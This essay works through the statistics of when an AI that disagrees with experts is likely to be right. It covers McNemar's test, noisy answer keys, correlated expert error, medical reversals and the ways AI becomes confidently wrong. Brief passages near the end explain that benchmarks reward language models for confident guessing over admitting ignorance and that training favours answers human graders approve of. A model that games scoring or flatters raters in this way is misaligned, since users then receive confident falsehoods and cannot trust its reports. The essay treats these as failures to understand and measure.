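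If half the patients were sick, the pattern would reverse, and the AI would be right in 79% of its lone alarms and 19% of its lone all-clears. This matters because researchers often fill their test sets with sick patients to save reading time. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) used 500 mammograms from Singapore, half of them from women with cancer. When the AI disagreed with consultant radiologists, its alarms were right 157 times and wrong 79 times, while its all-clears were right 17 times and wrong 66 times.

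Anyone who wants to use these counts for screening has to reweight them. In the German programme, 6.4 women in every 1,000 had cancer. At that rate, and with the same error rates as in Singapore, only about 1% of the AI's lone alarms would be right, and about 98% of its lone all-clears. (The German alerts did better than 1%, probably in part because the software raised them only for images it had rated highly suspicious.)

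### When both sides can be wrong

Many questions have more than two possible answers. If an AI diagnoses lupus and a physician diagnoses Lyme disease, the patient may have neither. Let w be the share of disputes in which both sides are wrong. Then

share of disputes in which the AI is right = 1/2 + (a − e)/(2d) − w/2.

The expert's share also falls by w/2. Suppose an AI gets 60% of difficult diagnoses right and a physician gets 50%, they disagree on 40% of cases, and both are wrong in 30% of those disputes. The AI is then right in 47.5% of disputes and the physician in 22.5%. The AI's diagnosis is more than twice as likely to be correct as the physician's, but it is still more likely to be wrong than right. A patient can't conclude that the doctor is right because the AI is probably wrong, though that reasoning would work on a yes-or-no question. It is often sensible to look for a third diagnosis.

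### Collecting the record

To estimate from real cases how often the AI is right when it disagrees with radiologists, someone has to record both judgments before either side sees the other's. Otherwise, when a radiologist accepts an AI alarm, the case isn't counted as a disagreement, and the remaining disagreements mainly show how well radiologists reject alarms.

The Singapore counts have this flaw. The radiologists read every mammogram twice, first without the AI and then, a month later, with it. The study's accuracy figures fit the dispute counts only if the counts come from the second round, when the radiologists could see the AI's scores. The first round would have given a better record.

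Someone also has to find out who was right in both kinds of dispute. Hospitals tend to follow up the alarms their own doctors raise. If they biopsy patients flagged only by the radiologist but don't follow up those flagged only by the AI, the cancers that only the AI flagged will be missing from the count, at least until they cause symptoms. Nobody has to check the cases where the AI and the radiologist agree, because those don't affect the share of disputes in which the AI is right. In the 10,000-patient example, a hospital could pick 100 disputes of each kind at random and follow up only those 200 patients.

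The disagreements chosen for checking have to be a random sample. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* describes a check of 11 cases in which an AI had flagged rib fractures that the radiology reports didn't mention. The researchers chose clinically relevant cases in which the patient had also had a CT scan. Doctors don't order CT scans at random, so this sample can show that the AI sometimes finds fractures that the reports omit, but not how often. The researchers call the check exploratory.

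### How many disputes are enough?

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, is the standard way to tell whether a split could be luck. It uses only the disputed cases. If the AI was right in b of them and the expert in c, the test statistic is

(b − c)²/(b + c).

If the two sides were really equally accurate, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A split of 21 to 13 gives 1.9, which shows little. A fair coin tossed 34 times would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. A split of 210 to 130 has the same proportions but gives 18.8, and a fair coin would do that less than once in 10,000 attempts. Put another way, the first split is compatible with the AI being right in anything from 45% to 76% of disputes, and the second with 56% to 67%. (Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found about this ratio across ten datasets,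 where only the AI was right in 21% of all cases and only the human in 13%.)

A big test set can contain very little evidence about disputes. If an AI and a panel answer 5,000 questions and differ on 34, the other 4,966 answers don't help show whether the AI or the panel is more accurate.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) compared several versions of the test in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* and found that the traditional exact version is too cautious. They prefer either the simple statistic above or a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. The choice matters in borderline cases. For a split of 16 to 6, the exact version gives a p-value of 0.053, just above the customary 0.05 threshold, and the mid-p version gives 0.035, which is below it.

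A more serious error is to count the same case many times. The consultants in Singapore produced 319 disputed readings from only 145 patients, because four consultants read each mammogram. If the AI misreads one image, it may be wrong in four disputes, and the ordinary test would count them as four separate pieces of evidence. The test also lumps alarms and all-clears together. Over all 319 readings the AI was right 174 times, or 55%, which is close to even, but its results for the two kinds of dispute were very different, so it is better to test each kind separately.

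### When the experts write the answer key

All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answers. If the ground truth is the experts' own consensus, the experts are right by definition, so e = 1, and the AI is wrong whenever it disagrees, so a = 1 − d. The formula then gives 1/2 − d/(2d) = 0. However good the AI is, it will be counted as right in none of its disagreements, and collecting more cases won't change that.

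The problem is easy to overlook when the experts who wrote the answer key are not the ones being tested. *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI news reporting, scored an AI judge against experts' verdicts on factual claims. Judged by those verdicts, the AI called claims false too readily. Fact-checkers then re-examined more than 200 claims the AI flagged as false and the experts marked as true. In 60% of them, either the AI was correct or the claim was ambiguous in some identifiable way. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained.

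That figure probably overstates how often the AI is right. It includes ambiguous claims as well as clear errors by the experts. And if fact-checkers re-examine only the AI's apparent mistakes, its score can only go up. A fair audit would include claims that the AI accepted and the experts rejected, along with some on which they agreed.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* shows how much an AI's measured accuracy can depend on the reference standard. The study tested an AI workflow that decides which published trials belong in a medical review. The first phase used the original reviewers' decisions as the standard, so if the AI included an eligible trial that the reviewers had overlooked, it would have counted as a mistake. In a later phase, two people checked every discrepancy, and across 12 reviews the workflow found 114 eligible studies where the original reviewers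 had found 64. Some of the extra studies may be newer, since the workflow was also updating the reviews, but none of them would have counted as correct under the first phase's standard.

Some questions may have no single correct answer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists judged whether an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The urologists agreed so little that the AI's accuracy depended on whose judgment served as the reference. The paper sensibly separates questions where a dissenting clinician has made an error, such as whether a medical note kept an emergency instruction, from questions where clinicians can differ for good reasons, such as whether the note is complete enough. An accuracy figure for the AI means much less on the second kind of question.

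*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* has the most detailed measurements of what happens when experts disagree about the answer key. It models an expert as a biased coin. If 60% of experts give the majority answer to a question, another equally trained expert should give that answer about 60% of the time. On 100 such questions, her chance of scoring 80 or more is about 16 in a million, however skilled she is.

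The researchers scored three radiologists and four AI models on 500 chest X-rays, against the majority label of five other radiologists for each finding. The three radiologists averaged 95% accuracy where the five had been unanimous and 63% where they had split three to two, close to the model's 60%.

The split labels also made real differences between humans and AI look smaller. For "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers, the radiologists matched 98% of the unanimous labels, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 each matched 72%. On the images with a three-to-two split, the radiologists scored 67% and the two models 60% and 62%, so the gap fell from 26 points to 7 or less. The paper reports a similar effect for enlarged hearts, but that is weaker evidence, because only about six of the 162 unanimous images showed one.

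The paper recommends reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement. This is a good way to expose a weak AI that looks expert only because the answer key is noisy, but it cannot show that a strong AI was right when it disagreed with the experts. If an AI detects a tumour that all five radiologists missed, the answer key will count that as an error, and a particularly bad one because the radiologists were unanimous.

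Agreement among AI systems doesn't show that they are right either. The three models in *CheXthought* often differed from radiologists about whether an X-ray showed anything wrong, but they differed from one another only 24.4% of the time. The models may share a mistake, or they may have noticed something the radiologists overlooked. Only evidence from outside both groups, such as what later happened to the patients, could show which.

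Even when a study doesn't rely on experts to decide the right answer, their judgment can still affect which cases it includes. In Singapore, Goh and colleagues used biopsies, or two years without a cancer diagnosis, to determine who had cancer, which is much better than a vote among experts. But they excluded cancers whose biopsy report came more than three months after the mammogram, to make sure that doctors had found them promptly. That rule removes cancers that everybody missed on the original images, which are the cases where an AI would have had the best chance to prove the doctors wrong.

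### From the record to a new question

Suppose a hospital has good records of past disputes between its AI and its doctors, and the AI alone now raises an alarm about a 45-year-old woman with dense breasts, scanned on a new model of scanner. The hospital could judge the alarm by the AI's record in all disputes, in all cases where only the AI raised an alarm, in such cases among women under 50, or in such cases from this scanner. She belongs to all of these classes, and each may give a different percentage. This is the reference class problem. The cases in a narrower class resemble hers more closely, but there are fewer of them, and the narrowest class contains only her own.

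There is no general solution, but one compromise is to start with the rate for the wide class and adjust it using the record of the narrow one. If the AI has been right in 16% of lone alarms overall and in 3 of 8 lone alarms for women like her, the hospital could treat the wide record as worth 20 cases, which gives an estimate of (0.16 × 20 + 3)/28, or 22%. The number 20 reflects a judgment about how much women like her differ from the rest. The hospital should choose both that number and the class before looking at the results, because anyone who can choose the class afterwards can usually find one that favours their side.

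It isn't always obvious which features should define the class. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examined 29,511 cases in which physicians judged whether an AI's answer to a health question met a given standard. The physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5% of cases, and medical specialty was almost useless for predicting which ones. A model using features such as the length and wording of the text could pick the disputed case from a pair only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Missing context was more informative, more than doubling the odds of disagreement. The study concerns disputes among physicians, not whether an AI is right when it contradicts them. Still, it gives reason to doubt that a record sorted by specialty will fit a new case much better than an unsorted one, and to ask first whether either side lacks information.

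An AI's track record can also come from an unusual population. The children in the fracture study, where the radiologists were right in 76 of 86 disputes, had osteogenesis imperfecta, a rare condition that makes bones fragile. Most of the AI's errors in those disputes were missed fractures. The study is strong evidence about other children with the condition, but less so about healthy children.

On harder questions, an AI can keep its lead over the experts while its dissent becomes much less informative. In the earlier example, the AI was 95% accurate and the expert 90%. If harder questions lower those accuracies to 70% and 65%, with errors still independent, the AI still leads by five points, but the two disagree on 44% of questions, and the AI is right in 56% of those disputes instead of 68%. If the lead also shrinks, the AI's advantage in disputes may vanish or reverse.

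Questions that nobody can check are often among the hardest, so the AI's record on them has to be estimated from questions that people can check. The best available test is probably to sort the checked questions by difficulty and see how the share of disagreements in which the AI was right changes. If that share falls from 80% on the easiest questions to 60% on the hardest, there is no basis for assuming 80% on a question harder than any of them. If it stays level, that is some reason to expect a similar share on harder questions, though the checked questions may differ from the others in ways unrelated to difficulty.

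### What stated confidence adds

An AI's record covers a class of cases, but the AI may also state its confidence in a particular case. When an expert disagrees with an AI that states a calibrated 95% confidence, the chance that the AI is right can be lower than 95%, because calibration is usually measured over all questions and the expert's disagreement is further evidence. The AI in the first example would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 95% confidence every time, but it would be right in only 68% of disputes.

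If the errors are independent, the odds that the AI is right in a dispute are its own odds of being right divided by the expert's. A confidence of 95% is odds of 19 to 1, and an expert who is right 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so the AI's odds in the dispute are 19 to 9, which is the same 68%. If the AI is 99% confident on a particular question, its odds are 99 to 1, and its chance of being right in the dispute rises to 92%. If it is only 80% confident, its chance falls to 31%, and the expert is more likely to be right even though the AI is more accurate overall.

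In practice the gain will often be smaller, because the questions an AI is most confident about tend to be easy for the expert too. If the expert is right on 97% of the questions where the AI is 99% confident, the AI's chance of being right when they disagree is 75% rather than 92%.

The safest course is to check whether the AI's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones in the cases where it disagrees with experts. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* gives a small example, in which the radiologists considered every lesion at least somewhat suspicious and the AI differed from them about how suspicious. In 16 cases, the AI rated the lesion more suspicious than the radiologists did. Seven of these lesions were cancers, with an average AI score of 74, against 45 for the benign ones. In 41 cases, the AI rated the lesion less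 suspicious, and eight were cancers. Their average score was 13, against 11 for the benign ones, a difference that could easily be chance. In these few cases, the AI's score helped distinguish cancers from benign lesions only when the AI was more suspicious than the radiologists.

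## How much an expert consensus proves, and how often it is overturned

How much agreement among experts proves depends on how likely they are to have made the same mistake. Suppose an AI that is right 95% of the time gives one answer to a yes-or-no question, and five experts, each right 90% of the time, all give the other. If all the errors are independent, the AI is right and all five experts are wrong on 0.95 × 0.1⁵ of questions, or about 1 in 100,000. The AI is wrong and all five experts are right on 0.05 × 0.9⁵ of questions, or about 2,950 in 100,000. So the AI is right in about one in 3,100 such disputes.

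If the five experts always make the same errors, perhaps because four copy the fifth, their votes provide no more evidence than one expert's vote. The AI is then right in 68% of disputes, the same as against a single expert.

Most real panels are somewhere in between. Suppose that on 2% of questions something misleads all five experts but doesn't affect the AI, and that on the other 98% their errors are independent as before. In 100,000 questions, the AI would be right against all five about 1,900 times and wrong against all five about 2,890 times. It would be right in 40% of these disputes, even though the experts share an error on only 2% of questions.

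That small rate of shared error matters more than how skilled each expert is. If each expert were right 95% of the time on the other questions, the AI's share would fall only from 40% to 33%. If the rate of shared error were 1% instead of 2%, it would fall to about 25%, and at 0.1% it would be 3%. Adding more experts doesn't solve the problem either, and can make it worse:

| Unanimous experts | AI is right if errors are independent | AI is right with a 2% shared error | AI is right if experts always err together |
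|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5% | 36% | 68% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 40% | 68% |
| 10 | almost never | 53% | 68% |
| 20 | almost never | 76% | 68% |

The third column rises because unanimity becomes suspicious. If twenty experts are each independently wrong on one question in ten, they will all be right on only 12% of questions, whereas a shared error makes them unanimous every time. *Too good to be true* (2016) finds the same effect in police line-ups. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased toward the suspect, ten witnesses who all pick him are weaker evidence of guilt than three who do. If one in 100 is biased and the suspect had a 50% chance of being guilty before the line-up, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise that chance to 95%.

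Unanimity in a field is suspicious only when you would expect some experts to disagree even if the majority were right. Chemists all agree that water contains hydrogen because the question is easy for them, and nobody would expect one in ten to get it wrong.

Radiologists seem to make some of the same errors. In the study of children's fractures, the AI was right 12% of the time when at least five radiologists contradicted it. Competent readers making independent mistakes would be unlikely to produce a figure that high, but it could easily arise if some fractures barely show on an X-ray, because many readers would miss the same ones.

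### Where shared error comes from

For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors wrongly agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. *When is consensus knowledge based?*, by the philosopher Boaz Miller, gives several reasons why the mistake lasted. An influential 1954 paper by Palmer, a prominent scientist, seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused ulcers, and that theory's defenders had much lower status. Accepted physiology implied that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Drug companies also had little reason to support a theory that implied one course of antibiotics would replace years of patented antacids.

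Deference to a leader, shared training and commercial incentives all favoured the same answer. Miller uses this case to challenge the philosopher Aviezer Tucker, who argued that a large and varied group is unlikely to agree on something false, because its members' biases would have to coincide. But unrelated biases can coincide, and across the many questions that scientists study, some will.

Experts who rely on the same data can also all be misled by it, so their agreement does not count as many independent pieces of evidence. In the 1990s, observational studies linked bypass surgery on a beating heart to better early results than surgery on a stopped heart, and many surgeons returned to the beating-heart method. Randomised trials did not confirm the advantage. One trial of 2,203 patients found more deaths after five years in the beating-heart group, and a larger one found no difference.

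Experts sometimes present a consensus in public while disagreeing in private. Miller describes a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on atomic radiation, in which leading geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty. A reader who counted the signatures would have greatly overestimated how much the geneticists agreed.

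Experts' agreement can count as evidence even if they didn't reach their conclusions separately, so Miller is right that causal independence is too strict a test. Goldman points out that if a group blindly follows a guru, its agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. But experts who talk to one another also catch one another's mistakes, and a large field can divide up work that no single member could do. Two scientists who have argued for a year may share fewer errors than two who have never met but learned from the same textbook.

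### Which consensuses deserve trust

Nobody can count the errors that a field shares today, because the experts would have to notice them first. Miller therefore suggests looking at how the field came to agree. He thinks a consensus probably reflects knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it, and that this is so when three conditions hold:

- **Social calibration.** The experts use the same standards of evidence, formalism and basic picture of what exists, so that they really are agreeing about the same thing.
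- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Different kinds of evidence all seem to support the conclusion, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- **Social diversity.** The people who agree have different backgrounds, interests and sources of money.

Miller illustrates the need for diversity with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Population studies find no link, and chemical studies fit that finding by suggesting that smoke becomes less harmful in open air. But tobacco companies turn out to have paid for all of the research. The evidence still looks as varied as before, but the companies' money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does.

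These conditions are worth checking, but they are matters of degree, and Miller gives no way to estimate a rate of shared error from them. They are also in tension, because social calibration requires everybody to accept the same standards of evidence, and everybody would then share any flaw in those standards. Diversity helps less than one might hope, since radiologists from twenty countries can all miss a fracture that the X-ray doesn't show. Consilience seems the most useful of the three for disputes with an AI. If biopsies, scans and survival records all support the doctors, a single misleading source of data can't explain their agreement.

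Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, proposes a simpler test, by which a scientific claim will last as long as science does if the relevant community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it would call the claim a scientific fact. He says that no claim meeting this standard, such as "smoking causes cancer", has ever been overturned.

The obvious counterexample is nineteenth-century physics, because physicists were confident of much that relativity and quantum theory later replaced. Vickers replies to critics in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?* that this community doesn't count because it was too small and uniform, mostly wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He adds that he can require as much diversity as he likes, since he argues only that passing the test is sufficient for a claim to last, not that it is necessary.

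That is logically fine, but it makes the perfect record less impressive. If a community can be judged insufficiently diverse after its consensus has collapsed, the record will stay perfect whatever happens. Vickers also doesn't say how many claims have passed. He lists 30 examples, and even if he had drawn them at random, 30 survivals in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. He chose them because they were secure, so they show even less about the failure rate.

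In *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science?*, Alai asks why a 95% consensus should be reliable at all. Scientists win prizes for proving their colleagues wrong, so it is hard to get nearly all of them to agree. But they also adopt views because others hold them, and Vickers concedes this and relies on the historical record instead. Alai suggests that successful risky predictions could justify a consensus. Adams and Le Verrier used Newton's theory to predict Neptune's position to within one degree. One degree on either side covers 1/180 of the circle, so Alai concludes that there was a 1 in 180 chance that their hypotheses were false.

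He is right that such predictions are strong evidence, but the number is the chance that a false theory would succeed by luck, not the chance that a successful theory is false. If 180 people with false theories each named a random position, we should expect one of them to be right.

I still expect Vickers's test to work extremely well in practice for claims that clearly pass it. If an AI denies that smoking causes cancer, the AI is wrong. But few disputes that trouble doctors and scientists are about such claims. It can also be hard to tell whether 95% of a field agrees, although *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to survey scientists about it.

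### How often medicine reverses itself

In medicine, researchers have gone through whole runs of journals and counted how established practices fared when tested, which is better evidence than a list of secure examples. They call it a medical reversal when a trial finds that an established practice is no better than an older or lesser one.

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) reviewed ten years of one leading journal. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covered three journals. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology journals* covered cancer research from 2009 to 2018.

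| Study | Articles or trials about a practice | Tests of an established practice | Reversals | Reversals as a share of those tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | 1,344 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 3,017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals* | 1,542 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

The reversal rate depends heavily on the denominator. Herrera-Perez and colleagues report that 13% of all the trials were reversals, but more than a thousand of the trials tested new treatments, which could not be reversed because they were not yet established. Among established practices, 24% failed. That share falls to 13% if we count only the 209 reversals that a systematic review of the evidence confirmed.

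These figures don't give the chance that a given medical practice is wrong. Researchers rarely spend millions testing practices as well accepted as setting broken legs, so the practices they test are more doubtful than the rest. Leading journals may also prefer surprising results. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or doctors used it outside trials, even if its use wasn't widespread, so some of the 396 practices may never have had a consensus behind them.

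Evidence can also reverse a practice without refuting the theory behind it. Stroke guidelines recommended compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those with thigh-length stockings and 10.5% of those without, and the stockings caused more skin problems and other harms. The trial gave doctors a good reason to stop using the stockings after a stroke, but it didn't refute the theory of how clots form.

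Some reversals don't show that the treatment fails. In a trial of nicotine patches for pregnant smokers, 9.4% quit with the patch and 7.6% with a placebo. The result is compatible with anything from a modest harm to nearly double the odds of quitting. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list it as a reversal, but a later review of several trials estimated that nicotine replacement raised quitting in pregnancy by about 40%. That benefit disappeared when the reviewers excluded trials without a placebo. An AI would have been right to call the evidence for patches in pregnancy weak, but might have been wrong to say that patches don't work.

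Large replication projects test individual published findings. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies, and of the 97 that had originally reported a statistically significant effect, 35 did so again. In 2018 Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 replicated. These success rates are poor, but a single finding is not a consensus, and other researchers often already doubted the weak ones. In the 2018 project, researchers who bet on the outcomes beforehand were good at predicting which experiments would fail.

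### The dissenters people remember

People who defend a lone dissenter usually mention one who turned out to be right. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, causes most stomach ulcers, and in 1984 Marshall infected himself with it to help make the case. A US government panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients in 1994, and the two men won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

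Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents drift. Most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century, until evidence from the sea floor persuaded them. Satellites can now measure the movement. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a metal alloy that crystallographers thought no crystal could produce. He had discovered quasicrystals, whose atoms are ordered but never repeat at regular intervals. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, never accepted the finding, but Shechtman won a Nobel Prize for it in 2011.

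Dissenters who are later vindicated are often only partly right. Wegener was right that continents move, but the forces he suggested were much too weak to move them. Shechtman refuted the assumption that all crystals repeat, but not the theorem that repeating crystals can't have the symmetry he saw.

Other dissenters were wrong. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most laboratories that tried to repeat the experiment failed, and the radiation that fusion should have produced was missing. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos sent from Switzerland to Italy had arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. They asked other scientists to look for a mistake, and within a year they had traced the result mainly to a badly connected cable.

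At the start, an outsider would have had trouble telling the dissenters who were right from those who were wrong by their credentials or confidence. Replication was a better guide, because other laboratories could make Shechtman's alloy and see its diffraction pattern but couldn't reliably produce Fleischmann and Pons's fusion.

We can't use cases like these to estimate how often dissenters are right, because most famous dissenters are famous for having been right. Cold fusion is one of the few failed dissents that people remember. Suppose that 1,000 scientists reject a consensus and 10 turn out to be right. If textbooks mention all 10 but only 5 of the 990 who were wrong, a reader will think that dissenters are right two times in three, when the true figure is 1%.

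An unbiased estimate of how often dissenters are right would have to start with a list of dissents compiled before the outcomes were known. For example, a historian could take every paper at the major geology conferences of 1950 that contradicted a view most geologists held, and check how many of those claims geologists accept today. She would need rules for partial successes like Wegener's and for disputes that are still open. She would also have to decide whether to include letters from amateurs, which could change the result greatly. The medical studies come closest to this because they include the practices that survived testing, but they count trials rather than dissenters.

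### Does the human record apply to an AI?

Even a good estimate of how often human dissenters are right might be badly wrong for an AI. A scientist who dissents may lose funding and the respect of her colleagues, so she has a reason to check her work carefully first and to be selective about which claims she disputes. An AI system faces almost no such risk and can challenge a thousand accepted claims in an afternoon.

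Suppose an AI checks 100,000 textbook claims, of which 500 are false, and judges both true and false claims with 95% accuracy. It will correctly reject 475 false claims and wrongly reject 4,975 true ones, so only 9% of its dissents will be right. Screening for a rare disease has the same problem and a similar remedy. If a second check is also 95% accurate and its errors are independent of the AI's, 64% of the dissents it confirms will be right. Publishing only the most impressive of these, without saying how many claims the AI rejected, will make the AI look much better than it is. An AI system's success in overturning a conjecture of Paul Erdős has the same limitation as evidence, because we can't tell from one success how many attempts failed.

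An AI may also disagree with experts too rarely. A language model learns from text in which the accepted view is usually the most common, and developers often train it further to give answers that human graders approve of. A diagnostic system trained on radiologists' labels can learn the mistakes those radiologists share. Such a system's agreement is weak evidence for the consensus, because it would probably have agreed even if the consensus were false.

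A model's dissent is harder to interpret. If training pushes a model toward the accepted answer and it still rejects that answer, strong evidence may be the reason. But the dissent may also be a random error, or the user may have asked for the best case against the consensus, which the model would have produced whatever the evidence. An easy first check is to ask the question several times in neutral wording. A dissent that disappears when the wording changes deserves little weight, though one that persists can still be a consistent mistake.

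A better estimate combines measurements of how often consensuses of the relevant kind fail and how well the AI distinguishes those that fail from those that last. Suppose an AI rejects 50% of the medical practices that later trials reverse and 10% of those that survive. If 24% of such practices fail, as in the three-journal study, the AI's rejections will be right about 61% of the time. If only 1% fail, its rejections will be right about 5% of the time. To estimate the AI's two rates fairly, researchers would have to use trials that reported their results after the AI answered, since otherwise it may have read about the reversals.

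## How an AI becomes confidently wrong

An AI system can consistently and confidently reject a true claim without good evidence. It may have learned the wrong pattern or the wrong target, encountered a kind of case it wasn't trained on, guessed, or followed its user's lead. Each of these faults needs a different test.

### Learning a shortcut

A system that learns from labelled examples will use any pattern that predicts the labels, even one unrelated to the question. This is called shortcut learning. In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A network could also identify which hospital an image came from almost perfectly, partly from details such as the metal marker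 technicians use to show left and right. It could therefore do well at finding pneumonia just by recognising Mount Sinai X-rays.

The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a system ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Their network scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking the images by hospital alone would have scored 0.86 on the first test.

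The network's confidence stays high because the shortcut works in the hospitals that supplied the training data. Developers often test a system on images they set aside from the same collection, and the shortcut works on those too.

In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily this happens by training networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer (AUC 0.73) or refried beans (0.63). Knees presumably show no sign of either habit, and the researchers linked the results to other differences among the patients and images. If an AI seems to see something in an image that experts say can't be there, it may have made a discovery, or it may be relying on differences like these.

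Kamran and colleagues (2024) tested a widely used hospital system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They measured how well it distinguished patients who developed sepsis from those who didn't, using a score called AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The system scored 0.62 on predictions made before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis. When the researchers also left out predictions made after doctors had begun testing or treatment, the score fell to 0.47. The system's predictions had probably relied on doctors' orders, which reflected their suspicions. An alarm from such a system deserves little weight when no doctor suspects sepsis, even if the system looks useful when it agrees with doctors.

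A hospital can check for a shortcut by testing the system on images from a source that supplied none of its training data. It can also black out the lungs in the images and run the system again. If the system still identifies the pneumonia patients, it isn't relying on their lungs.

### Learning the wrong target

Developers often can't train a system on what they care about, so they train it on something easier to measure. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients, but the software predicted medical costs. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. As a result, Black patients at the score that triggered automatic referral had an average of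 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The software's cost forecasts were accurate for both groups, so checking them against cost data would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with the patients' illnesses. They estimated that if the software had treated equally sick patients alike, Black patients' share of automatic referrals would have risen from 18% to 47%.

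A doctor who thinks a patient is sicker than such a score suggests may not be contradicting the software, because it estimated medical costs, not how sick the patient was. Researchers can also measure the wrong thing when they evaluate a system, as the British chest X-ray trial did by using reviewers' opinions instead of later cancer diagnoses.

### Meeting cases unlike the training data

Even a system that learned the right pattern can fail when the cases change, which researchers call distribution shift. Its confidence may rise as it fails. Many systems add up the evidence for a diagnosis into a score s and convert the score into a probability with the formula

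p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

A score of 2 gives a probability of 88%. If a new machine records the same measurements in units that make the numbers five times larger, the score might become 10, which gives 99.995%. The probability depends on how far the case lies from the dividing line between "sick" and "healthy", not on how many similar cases the training data included. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved that a common type of neural network assigns a probability of almost 100% to its answer for nearly any input that is far enough from its training data.

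The COVID-19 pandemic provided an example. Wong and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the same sepsis system in 24 US hospitals. Around the start of the pandemic, daily alerts rose by 43%, although the number of patients fell by 35%. Some of the extra alerts may have been right, since COVID-19 can cause sepsis. But doctors couldn't assume that an alert was as likely to be right as it had been a month earlier.

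For language models, an unfamiliar case can be an ordinary question in a language with less online text. UNESCO and University College London (UCL) tested up to 33 models in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* (November 2026). According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the models tested across languages averaged 88.6% accuracy in English, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. When the researchers asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects, models averaged 33.8%, about the same as guessing. The reference answers came from a climate simulator that could be wrong, so this last result needs some caution.

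The best test for distribution shift is to score the system on recent local cases before relying on it. Asking a language model the disputed question in a second language can also help, since a change in its answer would not reflect a change in the evidence.

### Guessing

Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces these to two stages of training.

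In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as spellings, follow patterns that it can learn, but a birthday is arbitrary. If a person's birthday isn't in the text, the model can't work it out, though it has learned what a birthday looks like. Kalai and colleagues show that

rate of producing falsehoods ≳ 2 × rate of misjudging whether a statement is valid,

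where the second rate comes from a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors. A model that can't tell real birthdays from false ones will misjudge half of them, so nearly all the birthdays it produces will be false.

If many facts appear exactly once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all, so the number that appear once gives a rough idea of how many are missing. When 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has only been through pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

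The second stage could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests reward guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is still more than zero. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model had more than a 75% chance of being right. Human raters add to the problem because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes.

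The researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Asking again in a fresh conversation is a good test for this kind of error, because guesses tend to differ each time.

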